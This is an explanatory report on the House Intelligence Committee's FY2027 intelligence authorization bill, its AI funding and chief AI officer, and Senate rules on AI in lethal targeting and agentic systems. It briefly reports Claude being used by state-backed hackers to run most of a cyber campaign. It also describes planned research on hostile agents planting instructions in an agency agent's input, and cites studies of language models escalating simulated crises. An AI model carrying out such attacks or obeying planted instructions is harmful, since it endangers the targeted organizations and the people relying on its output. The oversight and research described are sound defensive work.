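# The House Intelligence Committee's Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027

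## What the committee approved and how an intelligence authorization act works

The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 (H.R. 9624) is a US House bill that would authorize a year of spending by the 18 US intelligence agencies and set rules for their work. Congress takes up such a bill every year. The House Intelligence Committee approved this one on Monday 20 July 2026, in a closed session at the Capitol. The legislation-tracking page *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (BillTrack50, 2026) lists a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. The sponsor is the committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, a Republican from Arkansas. The committee's senior Democrat, or ranking member, is Jim Himes of Connecticut.

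The House Intelligence Committee set out the bill's four priorities in a summary the same day. The bill would authorize much more money for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, and create a chief AI officer for all the agencies. Agencies would have to show Congress what they spend on open-source intelligence, which is produced from publicly or commercially available information, and duplicate less of each other's work on it. The bill would strengthen counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spying, by improving workforce training and limiting money for laboratories and universities with certain foreign ties. Finally, it would bar agencies from concealing financial information from the congressional intelligence committees and give law enforcement powers to the inspector general who investigates waste and fraud across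 the agencies.

Crawford explained why he wanted stronger agencies and tighter oversight in the same bill in his opening statement, which the committee published as *Chairman Crawford Opens Full Committee Markup on the FY27 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026). He argued that many Americans no longer trust the agencies to report without bias, and that some of their concerns are legitimate. He also thought it dangerous to dwell on abuses while playing down the threat from China, Russia, Iran and others.

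### The agencies and their overseers

"Intelligence community" refers to the 18 agencies and offices together. The best known are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits human sources and writes analysis, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, as are the agencies that run spy satellites and interpret their images. Many of the rest are offices inside departments that mainly do other work, such as the Treasury, the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security. The community also includes parts of the FBI.

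The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates all of these agencies, supported by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Congress created the post in 2004, after the attacks of September 2001 exposed how poorly the agencies shared information. The director sets common priorities and assembles a joint budget but does not run the agencies day to day. The CIA has its own director, and the NSA answers to the secretary of defense. Many of the bill's provisions direct the DNI to issue guidance or gather information, and they rely on other officials to cooperate. President Trump's nominee for DNI, Jay Clayton, had appeared before the Senate only the week before the committee met, and some Republicans wanted to shrink the ODNI's staff substantially, as CyberScoop reported in *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*.

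Each chamber of Congress has one committee that oversees this work. Secret programs mostly avoid the public hearings, reporters and lawsuits that most government programs face, which is why Crawford called his committee the public's "eyes and ears into government activities which are restricted from public view." The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its own version, S. 4615, in May 2026. The two chambers have to agree on a single text, and they usually pass it inside the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law. They did so with last year's intelligence act, and Crawford and Himes welcomed its passage in December 2025.

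### How a short bill became a long one

Crawford introduced H.R. 9624 on 9 July with only a few basic provisions. According to BillTrack50's summary, that version authorized funds in general terms, gave two public dollar amounts, allowed for pay rises, referred to a secret list of further amounts, and stated that the act permits no activity that is otherwise unlawful. The summary does not mention AI, open-source intelligence or the inspector general.

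The committee added the rest at the markup, the meeting at which a committee debates a bill, votes on changes and decides whether to send it on. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) posted the new text with its notice of the meeting, as an "amendment in the nature of a substitute", a single amendment that replaces the whole body of a bill. The committee did the same a year earlier, and its report on that bill gives the wording: "Strike all after the enacting clause and insert the following." The number H.R. 9624 therefore covers two very different texts, and the July 9 version contains almost nothing of what the committee approved.

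The committee also adopted three amendments from Democrats on election security and another, on Iran, from Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, whose office announced it in *House Intelligence Committee Approves 2027 Funding Bill* (2026). It rejected an amendment from Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois on how the FBI may use intelligence money, according to his office's release, *Krishnamoorthi Secures Provisions on China, Iran, AI, and Prediction Markets* (2026). The committee then ordered the amended bill "reported", meaning it voted to send the bill to the full House, normally with a written report explaining it.

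According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, the committee typically writes and debates most of the bill behind closed doors and publishes an unclassified version afterwards. The public account of the debate therefore comes largely from press releases that members write to advertise their own wins. Crawford had hoped for a bipartisan result, and several Democrats claimed credit for parts of the bill, but the committee approved it by voice vote, so there is no tally of how many Democrats supported the whole bill.

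### Permission to spend and money to spend

The "funding bill" of Gottheimer's headline is common shorthand, and it is misleading. An authorization act gives permission and instructions: what the agencies may do, up to what amount and under which rules. The money comes from a different law, an appropriations act, which different committees write. For fiscal year 2027, which runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027, the process has four steps:

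1. The president asks for money. The DNI and the Defense Department publish the totals of the request and keep the details secret.
2. The two intelligence committees write the authorization, program by program, and add whatever new rules they want.
3. The appropriations committees write the spending bills. Most intelligence money travels in the one for defense. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence community together, without separating the two.
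4. The agencies spend what the appropriators provide, under the rules that the authorizers set.

The wording of the two kinds of bill shows the difference. An authorization refers to amounts "authorized to be appropriated". The draft defense spending bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) prepared in November provides that sums "are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated". Only the second wording lets an agency draw cash. If the intelligence committees authorize $100 million for a program and the appropriators provide $60 million, the agency has $60 million to spend.

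Under a special rule in the National Security Act of 1947, agencies may spend appropriated money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorized it. This gives the intelligence committees a veto in theory, but appropriators can get around it by inserting a sentence in the defense spending law that deems the money authorized until an intelligence act passes. No intelligence authorization act became law between December 2004 and October 2010, and the agencies kept operating throughout. The committees probably have more dependable influence through the rules they write, since no spending bill supplies those by default.

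### One public text and two secret ones

The public bill is only part of what the committee approved. Crawford told members that the bill, the "classified schedules of authorizations" and an annex together made up the committee's response to the president's request.

The classified Schedule of Authorizations lists the amounts, and the public bill makes it part of the law by referring to it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) states, though not in those exact words, that the schedule has the status of public law, so an agency that ignored it would be breaking a statute that the public cannot read.

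The committee's wording is "has the legal status of public law". The president and the two appropriations committees receive the House bill's schedule, according to *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* from PolicyRisk, another bill tracker.

The classified annex contains explanations and detailed directions to the agencies. It is part of the committee's report, which is not a statute, but Congress still expects agencies to follow it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal year 2026 says that the executive branch "shall comply with" all direction in both committees' reports. Agencies also have a practical reason to comply, since the same committees review their budgets the next year.

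Very few numbers are public. The largest is the $81.9 billion request for the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget. The DNI disclosed it in April, as a 2007 law requires, in *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, requested another $50.0 billion in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. That program is a separate budget for the armed forces' own intelligence needs. Together the requests total $131.9 billion. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Programs, Management, and Enduring Issues* put total spending on such programs at about $70 billion, not adjusted for inflation.

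Both trackers list two amounts in the bill itself. The Intelligence Community Management Account, which pays for ODNI and some shared functions, would get $591 million, plus further sums in the classified schedule. The CIA's retirement and disability fund would get $514 million. These figures describe the bill as introduced on 9 July, so the substitute could have changed them. The retirement figure has some outside support. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* includes $514 million in mandatory spending, and Congress customarily pays for the CIA fund through the defense appropriations bill. The two amounts total about $1.1 billion, a little over 1 percent of what the president requested for the National Intelligence Program.

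Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee approved more or less than the $81.9 billion request, how it divided the money among agencies, or what the annex orders them to do. Hiding intelligence money inside the defense budget is an old practice. Advocates of open government have long objected to it, and many argue that the end of the Cold War removed any justification, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Intelligence Spending*. The Department of War says the details remain classified "for national security reasons".

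### Four kinds of provision

The public text mixes provisions that bind the agencies to very different degrees.

In its summary, the committee promises to increase funding "significantly" for frontier AI in intelligence and cyber missions, but Federal News Network found no further detail in the unclassified text. Any amount the committee has set is secret, and the actual increase depends on the appropriators.

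Other provisions create an office or a power. For example, the bill would establish a chief AI officer in ODNI to advise the DNI and lead strategy for adopting AI across the agencies. Avril Haines, DNI under President Biden, designated such an officer without a statute requiring it, and Federal News Network could not determine whether anyone still does the job. A post written into law is harder to leave vacant or abolish quietly, but how much the officer achieves would depend on the DNI's backing and the agencies' cooperation.

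A prohibition is usually the firmest kind of provision, though how firm depends on the drafting. The House bill would require the DNI to issue guidance barring intelligence officers, employees and contractors from using nonpublic information to trade on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It makes an exception for trading that authorized intelligence activities require. The Senate committee's version would impose its ban by statute and keep it in force for two years after a person leaves. Earlier in 2026, prosecutors charged a US soldier with making more than $400,000 on the prediction market Polymarket by betting on the timing of the raid that captured Venezuela's ousted president, Nicolás Maduro.

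The least demanding provisions require an agency only to produce a report. Gottheimer's amendment would give the DNI 180 days from enactment to produce a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' formal joint judgment on a question, about the threat from Iran over the next five years. The estimate would have to cover the stability of the regime, the nuclear and missile programs, allied armed groups such as Hezbollah, and the Strait of Hormuz, and include an unclassified summary. The amendment would not require anyone to change a policy. Congress sometimes responds to late reports by making funding depend on their delivery. One of the election amendments would withhold part of ODNI's funding until overdue reports arrive.

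## The case for wider use of frontier AI in the intelligence agencies

The House Intelligence Committee's Republican majority wants the agencies to use the strongest AI models much more widely because it sees AI as a contest with foreign rivals, above all China. Crawford said the bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race." The committee's summary lists the Chinese Communist Party first among the adversaries the bill should counter, and it ties the extra money for frontier models to "intelligence and cyber missions."

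The committee published little argument beyond that, but executive branch officials have said more, especially about the need for speed. A few weeks before the markup, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). On AI, the committee is pushing the agencies in a direction President Trump had already chosen. His national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered them to buy AI faster and work more with commercial suppliers, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026).

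The argument is roughly that analysts and cyber operators with better models work faster and catch more, and that China's services will use the best models they can get. American companies build the leading models, but American agencies receive them late because buying software and clearing it for classified networks takes a long time. Congress should therefore pay for access and put one person in charge of adoption. This last step is the weakest, since it holds only if the delays come from a shortage of money and leadership.

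### What the models can do in cyber operations

Much cyber work is reading and writing code. Operators look for flaws in software, write programs that exploit or repair them, and search network records for signs of an intruder. Language models handle code and network records well, which makes them useful to both attackers and defenders.

Two public episodes from 2025 support the majority's emphasis on cyber missions. That August, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a two-year contest for automated systems that find and fix software flaws. The finalists' systems, which combined commercial language models with older analysis tools, found most of the flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used open-source programs, along with 18 real ones.

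In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to target about 30 organizations. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. It said that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, that people stepped in at a few decision points, and that the attackers got into a small number of their targets. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work.

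This second case involves both China and cyber operations, so it gives the majority's argument considerable support. But the hackers used an American product on sale to the public, and did not need a better model than the one American agencies could buy. Wider access would help the agencies keep up with such attackers, and perhaps defend against them, but might not put the agencies ahead. Models have also improved considerably since 2025, so both cases probably understate what an agency could do with a current model.

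The armed forces make a similar argument about volume and speed. US Cyber Command, which runs military operations on computer networks, wants AI that lets its staff "respond to threats faster than human operators alone can achieve", according to budget documents that Matishak (2026) quotes in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*.

### How much money, and for what

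The committee promises to raise funding "significantly", but any amount is secret, so readers cannot tell whether that means a tenth more or ten times as much. Outsiders also do not know what the agencies spend on these models now, because ODNI ruled out releasing other classified figures when it published the total budget request.

Military spending on AI gives some sense of scale. Cyber Command requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million for 2027, nearly 28 times as much, Matishak reports. The command works alongside the NSA at Fort Meade in Maryland, but it is a military command, not one of the 18 intelligence agencies. In mid-2025 the Defense Department also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which cover defense work generally. These figures suggest that a large percentage increase in AI spending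 can still be small beside the intelligence budget. Cyber Command's $138 million request is less than 0.2 percent of the $81.9 billion requested for the National Intelligence Program.

The committee's wording, "expanded access and use", is broad enough to cover several costs. An agency has to pay the developer for use of a frontier model. Before staff can use it on secret material, someone must also install it on computers cleared for that material, connect it to the agency's data and keep it up to date. Chips and secure data centers may well cost more than the license. How the money is split among these costs matters, because a license is of little value to an analyst whose network cannot run the model.

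### A chief AI officer who already exists

The bill's other main measure is the chief AI officer in ODNI. Neither the committee's summary nor Federal News Network's account covers who would choose the officer, whether the Senate would have to confirm the choice, or whether the officer could overrule an agency.

ODNI has had such an officer since 2024. John Beieler took on the role while remaining Avril Haines's top adviser on science and technology, Federal News Network reported at the time. He led a council of AI chiefs from the 18 agencies. The council reported directly to Haines and had been meeting every two weeks.

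Haines strengthened the arrangement on 17 January 2025, three days before she left office, by signing Intelligence Community Directive 505, an order from the DNI that binds the agencies. Under ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the DNI "shall designate" a chief AI officer, who has 24 listed duties. The officer advises the DNI, chairs the council, sets up a framework for managing risk, and designates a central registry in which agencies record their AI models. The officer also issues guidance on using AI to analyze data about Americans. Trump's administration later made technical changes to the directive to reflect the repeal of earlier orders on diversity, but kept the requirement to designate the officer.

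The post is also filled, although Federal News Network found this unclear in July. ODNI's *Leadership* page names Allison Curran, a chemist by training who has worked on technology policy at the White House. She coordinates AI for the intelligence community and chairs the council of AI chiefs. She also has at least two other jobs, as deputy DNI for policy and capabilities and as ODNI's director for science and technology.

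### What the law already provides

Section 3334m of title 50 of the US Code already mentions the officer and assigns the officer work, so Federal News Network's report that the position "doesn't exist in statute" is not quite right. Congress enacted the section in the intelligence act for fiscal year 2023 and has amended it since.

The older version, available on the government's govinfo site with amendments up to December 2023, does not provide for a central AI officer. It makes the DNI responsible for AI policies and requires each agency head to identify a senior official as the agency's "element lead" for AI. The 2023 amendments required the DNI to set minimum guidelines for evaluating and auditing models, checking whether outsiders could tamper with them, and documenting what contractors supply.

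The current version, as congress.wiki reproduces it, has two new subsections. One extends the DNI's AI policies, as far as possible, to models that are available to the public but run inside classified systems, which describes a commercial frontier model on an agency's secret network. The other gives duties to the "Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer of the Intelligence Community":

- The officer, "or any officer designated by" the DNI, must set standards for testing models in proportion to the risk. The standards must cover performance, safety, fairness and lawfulness, among other things, in common uses such as translation and recognizing objects in images.
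- The officer must set standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test models before they buy them. Here the law names no substitute.

Congress assigned duties to an officer without creating the position, and the section does not provide for an appointment, a term or a reporting line. A DNI who left the post empty could give responsibility for the testing standards to someone else, but nobody would have the duty to set the computing standards.

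Some of the newer material comes from section 6602 of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025), that section renamed the agencies' AI leads "Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers", a title Haines's directive had already introduced. It did not add the testing duties, which very probably came from a neighboring section of the same act, because section 6602 refers to the provision on agency leads as subsection (c), while in the current law it is subsection (e), after the two additions.

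| Source of the rule | Community-wide chief AI officer | AI officials in each agency |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3334m after the 2023 amendments | No mention | Agency heads must identify a "lead" |
| Directive 505 (January 2025) | The DNI must designate one | Agency heads must designate a chief AI officer |
| Section 3334m now | Has duties on testing and secure computing, but no provision creates the post | Agency heads must identify a chief AI officer |
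| House bill | Creates the post within ODNI | No reported change |

The House bill would therefore fill a real but narrow gap, since at present a DNI could end the post by rewriting the directive.

### What slows the agencies down

Most public evidence of slow adoption comes from officials describing their own plans. It shows what they want to fix more clearly than how far behind their agencies are, but it still points to several separate obstacles.

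Contracting is the issue officials raise most. The CIA has set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships so that companies deal with one office. Collins reports that it has already engaged with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The agency also turned its digital innovation directorate into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which concentrates on cybersecurity, data and computing infrastructure. The NSA planned to begin a reorganization, including a new AI center, in October 2026 and to have it fully working by January 2027. Collins's article also advertises a conference for contractors and gives no figures on how many staff use AI or how well it works, so it is better evidence of effort than of results.

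Congress has also tried to help with contracts. According to AGORA's copy, Section 6602 orders the intelligence community's chief information officer to give agencies model contract terms that settle rights over data, reduce dependence on any one company's technology and encourage competition. Agencies must consider the terms but do not have to use them.

Scattered effort is another problem. "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing," a Cyber Command official told Matishak, and current and former officials could not tell where the command's AI work was centered. Several people wanted the new chief AI officer, Ronzelle Green, to pull the projects together. But Cyber Command had created that job the year before, and the projects remained scattered. This shows that appointing a coordinator is not enough, though it is only a partial test of the House committee's remedy, because the first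 holder of the job had little money and the large budget request came later.

Secrecy creates another kind of delay. Under Directive 505, an AI system must run on computers approved for the most sensitive data it handles or could reveal. If a model might reproduce secrets it has seen, its output takes the highest classification of all that material by default. If an agency let such a model read both top secret reports and newspapers, a summary of the newspapers would start out as top secret, and a colleague with a lower clearance could not read it unless existing guidance allowed staff to mark it differently. The rule guards against a model revealing a secret without anyone noticing, but it makes a single shared model much less useful.

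The agencies also have many internal checks. ODNI's directive gives agency heads 21 duties, including assessing the impact of AI systems, auditing them periodically, registering each model and keeping an inventory of restricted uses. Supporters of faster adoption may see these duties as obstacles, while others see them as the reason to trust the systems at all. The House bill would add further reporting and labeling duties for AI.

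### Would money and a coordinator remove the obstacles?

Extra funding would help most with computing. An agency can reduce the classification problem by running separate copies of a model for different levels of secrecy, but each copy needs its own approved machines. The money would also pay for testing facilities and for connecting models to the databases analysts use. If agencies have promising projects but no secure place to run them, the committee's remedy fits the problem well.

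It fits contracting less well, because a larger budget does not shorten a security review or settle who owns the data that a model processes. More money could even make scattered spending worse, since each office with new funds can buy its own product. This risk is the best argument for pairing the money with a coordinator.

The coordinator's powers are weak, however. The directive already requires the chief AI officer to help systems work together, align the agencies' classification practices and resolve their disagreements about whether a model can reveal secrets. The reported duties in the House bill, advice and strategy, go no further. An agency can waive one of the minimum practices for managing AI risk on its own authority, and normally informs the officer within three days. The CIA and the NSA have also been reorganizing, and their directors control the staff and contracts that determine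 how quickly AI spreads.

The officer would probably have the most influence through the budget. Section 3334m (congress.wiki) requires the DNI to give agencies guidance on budgeting for AI, including the data and computing it needs. An officer who wrote that guidance, and had the DNI's support when agencies ignored it, could influence what they buy.

Jay Clayton became DNI in August 2026. In October, Trump chose him to lead the "Super Intelligence Force", a new White House body that coordinates the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). In November, Clayton also took temporary charge of the White House cyber office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). A DNI with this much authority over AI could give the chief AI officer real influence, although Clayton and his current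 AI officer each hold three jobs.

ODNI has fewer people to register models, compare contracts and settle disputes among 18 agencies. DiMolfetta reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (2026) that the acting DNI removed about 50 ODNI staff in less than a week in June 2026, and that the cuts reached a "key coordination function". The Senate committee would shrink the office further, partly by abolishing the post of chief data officer, with whom the AI officer must agree on standards for training data.

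The coordinator faces a modest test before the House bill can take effect. By 18 December 2026, the community's chief information officer must work with the chief AI officer to identify the AI systems that agencies could most easily reuse. Each agency's AI chief must then adopt a policy to promote sharing the code and models behind them. Congress limited that duty to sharing that is practical and consistent with protecting intelligence sources and methods, so an agency that prefers not to share its tools will have grounds to refuse.

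## The case for disclosure and limits on intelligence AI

Members of Congress who want rules for intelligence agencies' use of AI mostly accept the case for adopting it. The most active is Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Four of the five provisions listed in his office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* concern AI. Kelly argues there that Congress "has a responsibility to understand how it's being used" and should add safeguards before problems arise.

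His argument is strongest for secret uses of AI that involve lethal force. Customers, reporters, researchers and courts can expose a commercial AI product's mistakes, but they rarely learn what happens on a classified network. The two intelligence committees are among the few outsiders who could notice a pattern of errors, and they depend on the agencies to tell them about those errors.

Some of those errors can get people killed, because intelligence agencies help the armed forces choose targets. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told the House Intelligence Committee that his agency had meant to propose the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency as the target. An officer had located the building by an unsound method, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake listed the embassy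 at its old address. The case shows how a weak judgment can turn into precise coordinates that later reviewers trust. It did not involve AI, but an AI system that drafts many such assessments could repeat one bad method in all of them.

Few members of the Senate Intelligence Committee seem to have objected to rules of this kind. The committee approved its bill by 14 votes to 3, and the dissenting views in its report concern secret activities, whistleblowers and Senate confirmation of officials, not AI. *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from the office of Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, the committee's vice chairman, presents the bill as improving "support to and oversight of" the agencies' use of AI.

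### A review of lethal targeting, and labels that stay attached

Section 702 of the Senate bill would require the DNI to assess within 60 days of enactment whether the agencies' policies adequately address the risks of using AI in intelligence for lethal strikes. Within 90 days the DNI would also have to review every workflow that uses AI for this purpose. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, would study how frontier models could introduce bias or errors and suggest ways to catch them.

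The DNI would then have until day 180 to send the intelligence committees an unclassified report, with a classified annex if needed. It would have to identify the AI tools, how much autonomy they have, and whether a person must check their output before anyone passes it on. It would also have to explain whether users know the tools' limits, such as when their training data end and which databases they cannot reach. The committee probably lacks good answers to these basic questions, or it would not ask them in a statute.

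The review need not lead to any changes, because the DNI would have to adjust policies only "as the Director considers appropriate".

Section 706 would require the DNI to set a labeling policy within 60 days for agencies whose intelligence could reasonably help someone develop or choose a lethal target. Each label would have to show that AI contributed, which system or model was used, what task it did, and whom to ask about its data or performance. In the Belgrade case, a similar note about the officer's method might have prompted someone to check the address another way.

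Kelly's office describes the label as visible to "all users, including military personnel", and as a prompt for further checks where appropriate. The bill's wording is narrower on both points. The label must stay visible to anyone who handles the data "on a system of the intelligence community", so a military officer who logs on to an intelligence network would see it. But if someone copies the assessment to a military command's own network, where the officers closest to the strike may be working, section 706 does not clearly require the label to go with it. The section also does not require anyone who sees the label to make further checks.

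### Rules for systems that act

Section 703 covers agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The bill defines them as systems that choose a sequence of actions to reach an objective and can execute those actions directly on information systems, data or outside services. It excludes systems that only produce information or advice for a person to act on.

The DNI would have a year to review whether the agencies' methods of checking identity and controlling access, which were designed mainly for people, work for AI agents. An analyst has a clearance, a password and a list of databases she may open, and if she misuses them, investigators can trace the misuse to her. But an AI agent may act for several analysts with different clearances, or pass part of a task to another agent. The review would therefore have to cover how an agent identifies itself as nonhuman,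 how much of a person's clearance it should inherit, and whether investigators can trace each of its actions to a cleared individual.

After the review, the DNI would have to issue guidance on how agencies may use agents and what information the agents may reach. The section sets no deadline for that guidance. It lists safeguards that the DNI must consider but need not adopt:

- Agencies would document what an agent can reach, with what permissions and for which missions.
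- They would log its actions and the inputs behind them, and have a way to reverse unauthorized ones.
- They would monitor agents continuously for security incidents and unexpected behavior.
- They would prefer open technical standards that several model providers support.

Until the review is complete, the DNI could not let an outside department or agency use the intelligence community's information in an agentic system. This is the firmest restriction in section 703, and the committee left it out of its summary of the section. The bill does not define "external department or agency". The phrase could plausibly cover a military command such as Cyber Command, which uses a great deal of the intelligence agencies' information.

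Section 703 would also set up a process for tracking incidents in each agency, but only those that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. That would include a hacker corrupting a model's data, but probably not a model that is working normally and mistakes a clinic for an arms depot.

### Notice before deployment

Under section 705, the DNI would send the intelligence committees a report on new uses of AI within 90 days of enactment and every 180 days after that, until October 2032. Each report would cover the uses any agency was considering for the following year. It would describe their risks and advantages, the planned safeguards, the testing done so far, the testing still needed, and whether the agencies could pay for it.

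An agency would have to report three kinds of AI use as novel: a capability missing from its existing inventory of AI uses, a use that breaks a restriction in that inventory, and any use that executive branch policy defines as "high-impact". The last category could cover familiar technology when the stakes are high. But a president could also reduce what agencies must report by narrowing the definition.

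The committees would receive notice but have no veto. They could ask questions, hold a hearing or cut the program's authorization the next year. The public would learn nothing directly from the reports, which would all be classified. An agency could also conceive and deploy a new use between two reports, and Section 705 does not require a separate notice in that case.

The National Security Act already requires the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones it anticipates. But agencies decide what is significant, and an official could easily regard a new model as a routine software purchase. Section 705 would reduce that discretion by listing what to report and when.

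### Two research programs and a ban

Sections 707 and 708 would require studies by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence community's research agency. One study would examine how the agencies' own use of AI might lead to unintended escalation with a foreign country. The bill's examples include analysis that fails to weigh other explanations, automated sorting of images and intercepts, and operations too fast for anyone to verify the output independently. IARPA would simulate some of these scenarios and look for remedies.

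In the other study, IARPA would use frontier models in isolated test environments to look for weaknesses, including those that appear when a hostile AI system interacts directly with an American one during an attack. For example, an intruder's AI agent might plant text that an agency's agent reads as an instruction.

The schedule for both studies is very short. IARPA would have up to 90 days to begin and would have to brief Congress within 180 days of enactment, which could leave about three months for the research. Both studies also depend on appropriators for funding.

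Some public evidence on escalation already exists. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of rival countries in simulated crises. All five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and no intelligence agency is known to let a model make such choices. A more likely danger is that a model's misreading of events reaches a human leader as finished analysis, which is closer to what IARPA would study under section 707.

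Section 711 would ban models that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but it would not stop an agency from using a model that is unreliable at identifying targets. Agencies would have to remove a model from their national security systems within 180 days if an agency head confirmed that it failed the relevant part of a federal risk standard, or that a federal court had found it produced such images. The agency head could instead keep the model by adding safeguards, give the provider a chance to fix it, or waive the ban for national security or research reasons and notify Congress within seven days.

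### What the House bill would add

There is little public information about AI oversight in the House bill. Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, helped secure "new oversight of how artificial intelligence is deployed across the Intelligence Community", according to a release from his office. The release does not identify the section of the bill, explain who would report to whom, or mention lethal targeting. The adopted Democratic amendments that CyberScoop described all concerned elections, so his AI language probably entered the bill while the committee was drafting it.

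The House Intelligence Committee (2026) promises to advance the agencies' "capabilities, coordination, and safety" in AI, but it proposes to do this with more money for frontier models. It also lists stronger requirements for sharing information on AI threats and safety. Federal News Network found one more AI provision, an evaluation of how AI could help agencies manage open-source intelligence collection. The evaluation seems to be mainly about AI's usefulness.

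The table compares the Senate text with the House provisions that the committee, its members and reporters have described. A blank entry for the House means that none of these sources described such a provision, but the House text may still contain one.

| Subject | Senate bill | House bill, from public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI in lethal targeting | DNI reviews policies and workflows, then reports within 180 days (section 702) | No specific measure described |
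| Labels on AI output | Required for intelligence that could inform lethal targeting (706) | No specific measure described |
| Agentic systems | Access review within a year, then guidance; no use of intelligence in other departments' agents before the review ends (703) | No specific measure described |
| New uses of AI | Classified report to Congress every 180 days until October 2032 (705) | "New oversight" of deployment, without published details |
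| Risks and threats | Research on escalation and hostile AI (707, 708) | More sharing of information on AI threats and safety |
| Prohibited models | Models that generate certain sexual images, with waivers (711) | No specific measure described |
| Community-wide chief AI officer | New duties for the officer, but no provision creating the post | Creates the post in ODNI |

The last row is a reason to combine the bills. The House committee would make sure that there is a chief AI officer, and the Senate committee would have that officer review the agencies' tests, set up the incident process, coordinate both research programs and study how to track AI-generated intelligence.

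### One target assessment

Suppose an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency asks an AI system whether an armed group stores weapons in a particular warehouse. The system searches satellite images, intercepted messages and older reports. It drafts an assessment that the building holds rockets and files the draft in a database that military planners use. One of the older reports is out of date, and the building is now a clinic.

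**If neither bill became law**, several existing rules would still apply. Current law requires testing standards in proportion to risk. The minimum guidelines summarized in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* also cover audits and tracking how a change to a model affects linked systems. Directive 505 requires the agency to register the model and assess its impact. The community's analytic standards tell analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, so a careful analyst might disclose the system's role. The military would also review the target under its own rules and the law of war. But no AI statute would require a label that the planner can see, or a specific notice to Congress that an AI agent now drafts target assessments.

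Under the House bill, a statutory chief AI officer would lead the strategy for such tools, and Krishnamoorthi's provision might require the agency to report on this one. More money for frontier models would make the situation more common. Public accounts of the bill do not mention any requirement to tell the planner about the system's role.

Under the Senate bill, the draft would need a label naming the system and its task, as long as it stayed on an intelligence network. The DNI would review the workflow and describe it to Congress. The next report on novel uses would have to include the system if the agency was still only considering it when the report came due, and if it was either new to the inventory or counted as high-impact. A system already in service before the first report might never appear in these reports, though it should turn up in the targeting review.

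The rules on agents probably apply to this system because it files the assessment itself. If it only handed the draft to the analyst, the agency could argue that the system was exempt because it produced advice for a person to act on, even though the clinic would be in just as much danger. The labels and the targeting review would still apply, since neither depends on the definition of an agent.

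The label would give the planner a reason to ask which records the system used, and someone to ask, though it would not reveal that the old report was wrong. If nobody asked and the error emerged only after a strike, the incident process would probably not cover it, because nobody had tampered with the system.

### What an agent's log can show

In the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude gave the hackers login details that did not work. The hackers could find such a mistake by trying to log in, but a military planner who reads a false entry in an intelligence database usually has no quick way to check it. This supports the Senate committee's interest in logs, traceable actions and ways to undo them, although a single case cannot show how often agents make such errors.

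However, logs may not be enough. Section 703 would have the DNI consider logging an agent's actions and inputs but does not mention its reasoning. In the clinic example, such a log could show that the system had read the outdated report but might not show why the system relied on it. The section's broader call for continuous monitoring could also cover any reasoning the system writes out.

### Do reports and labels slow urgent work?

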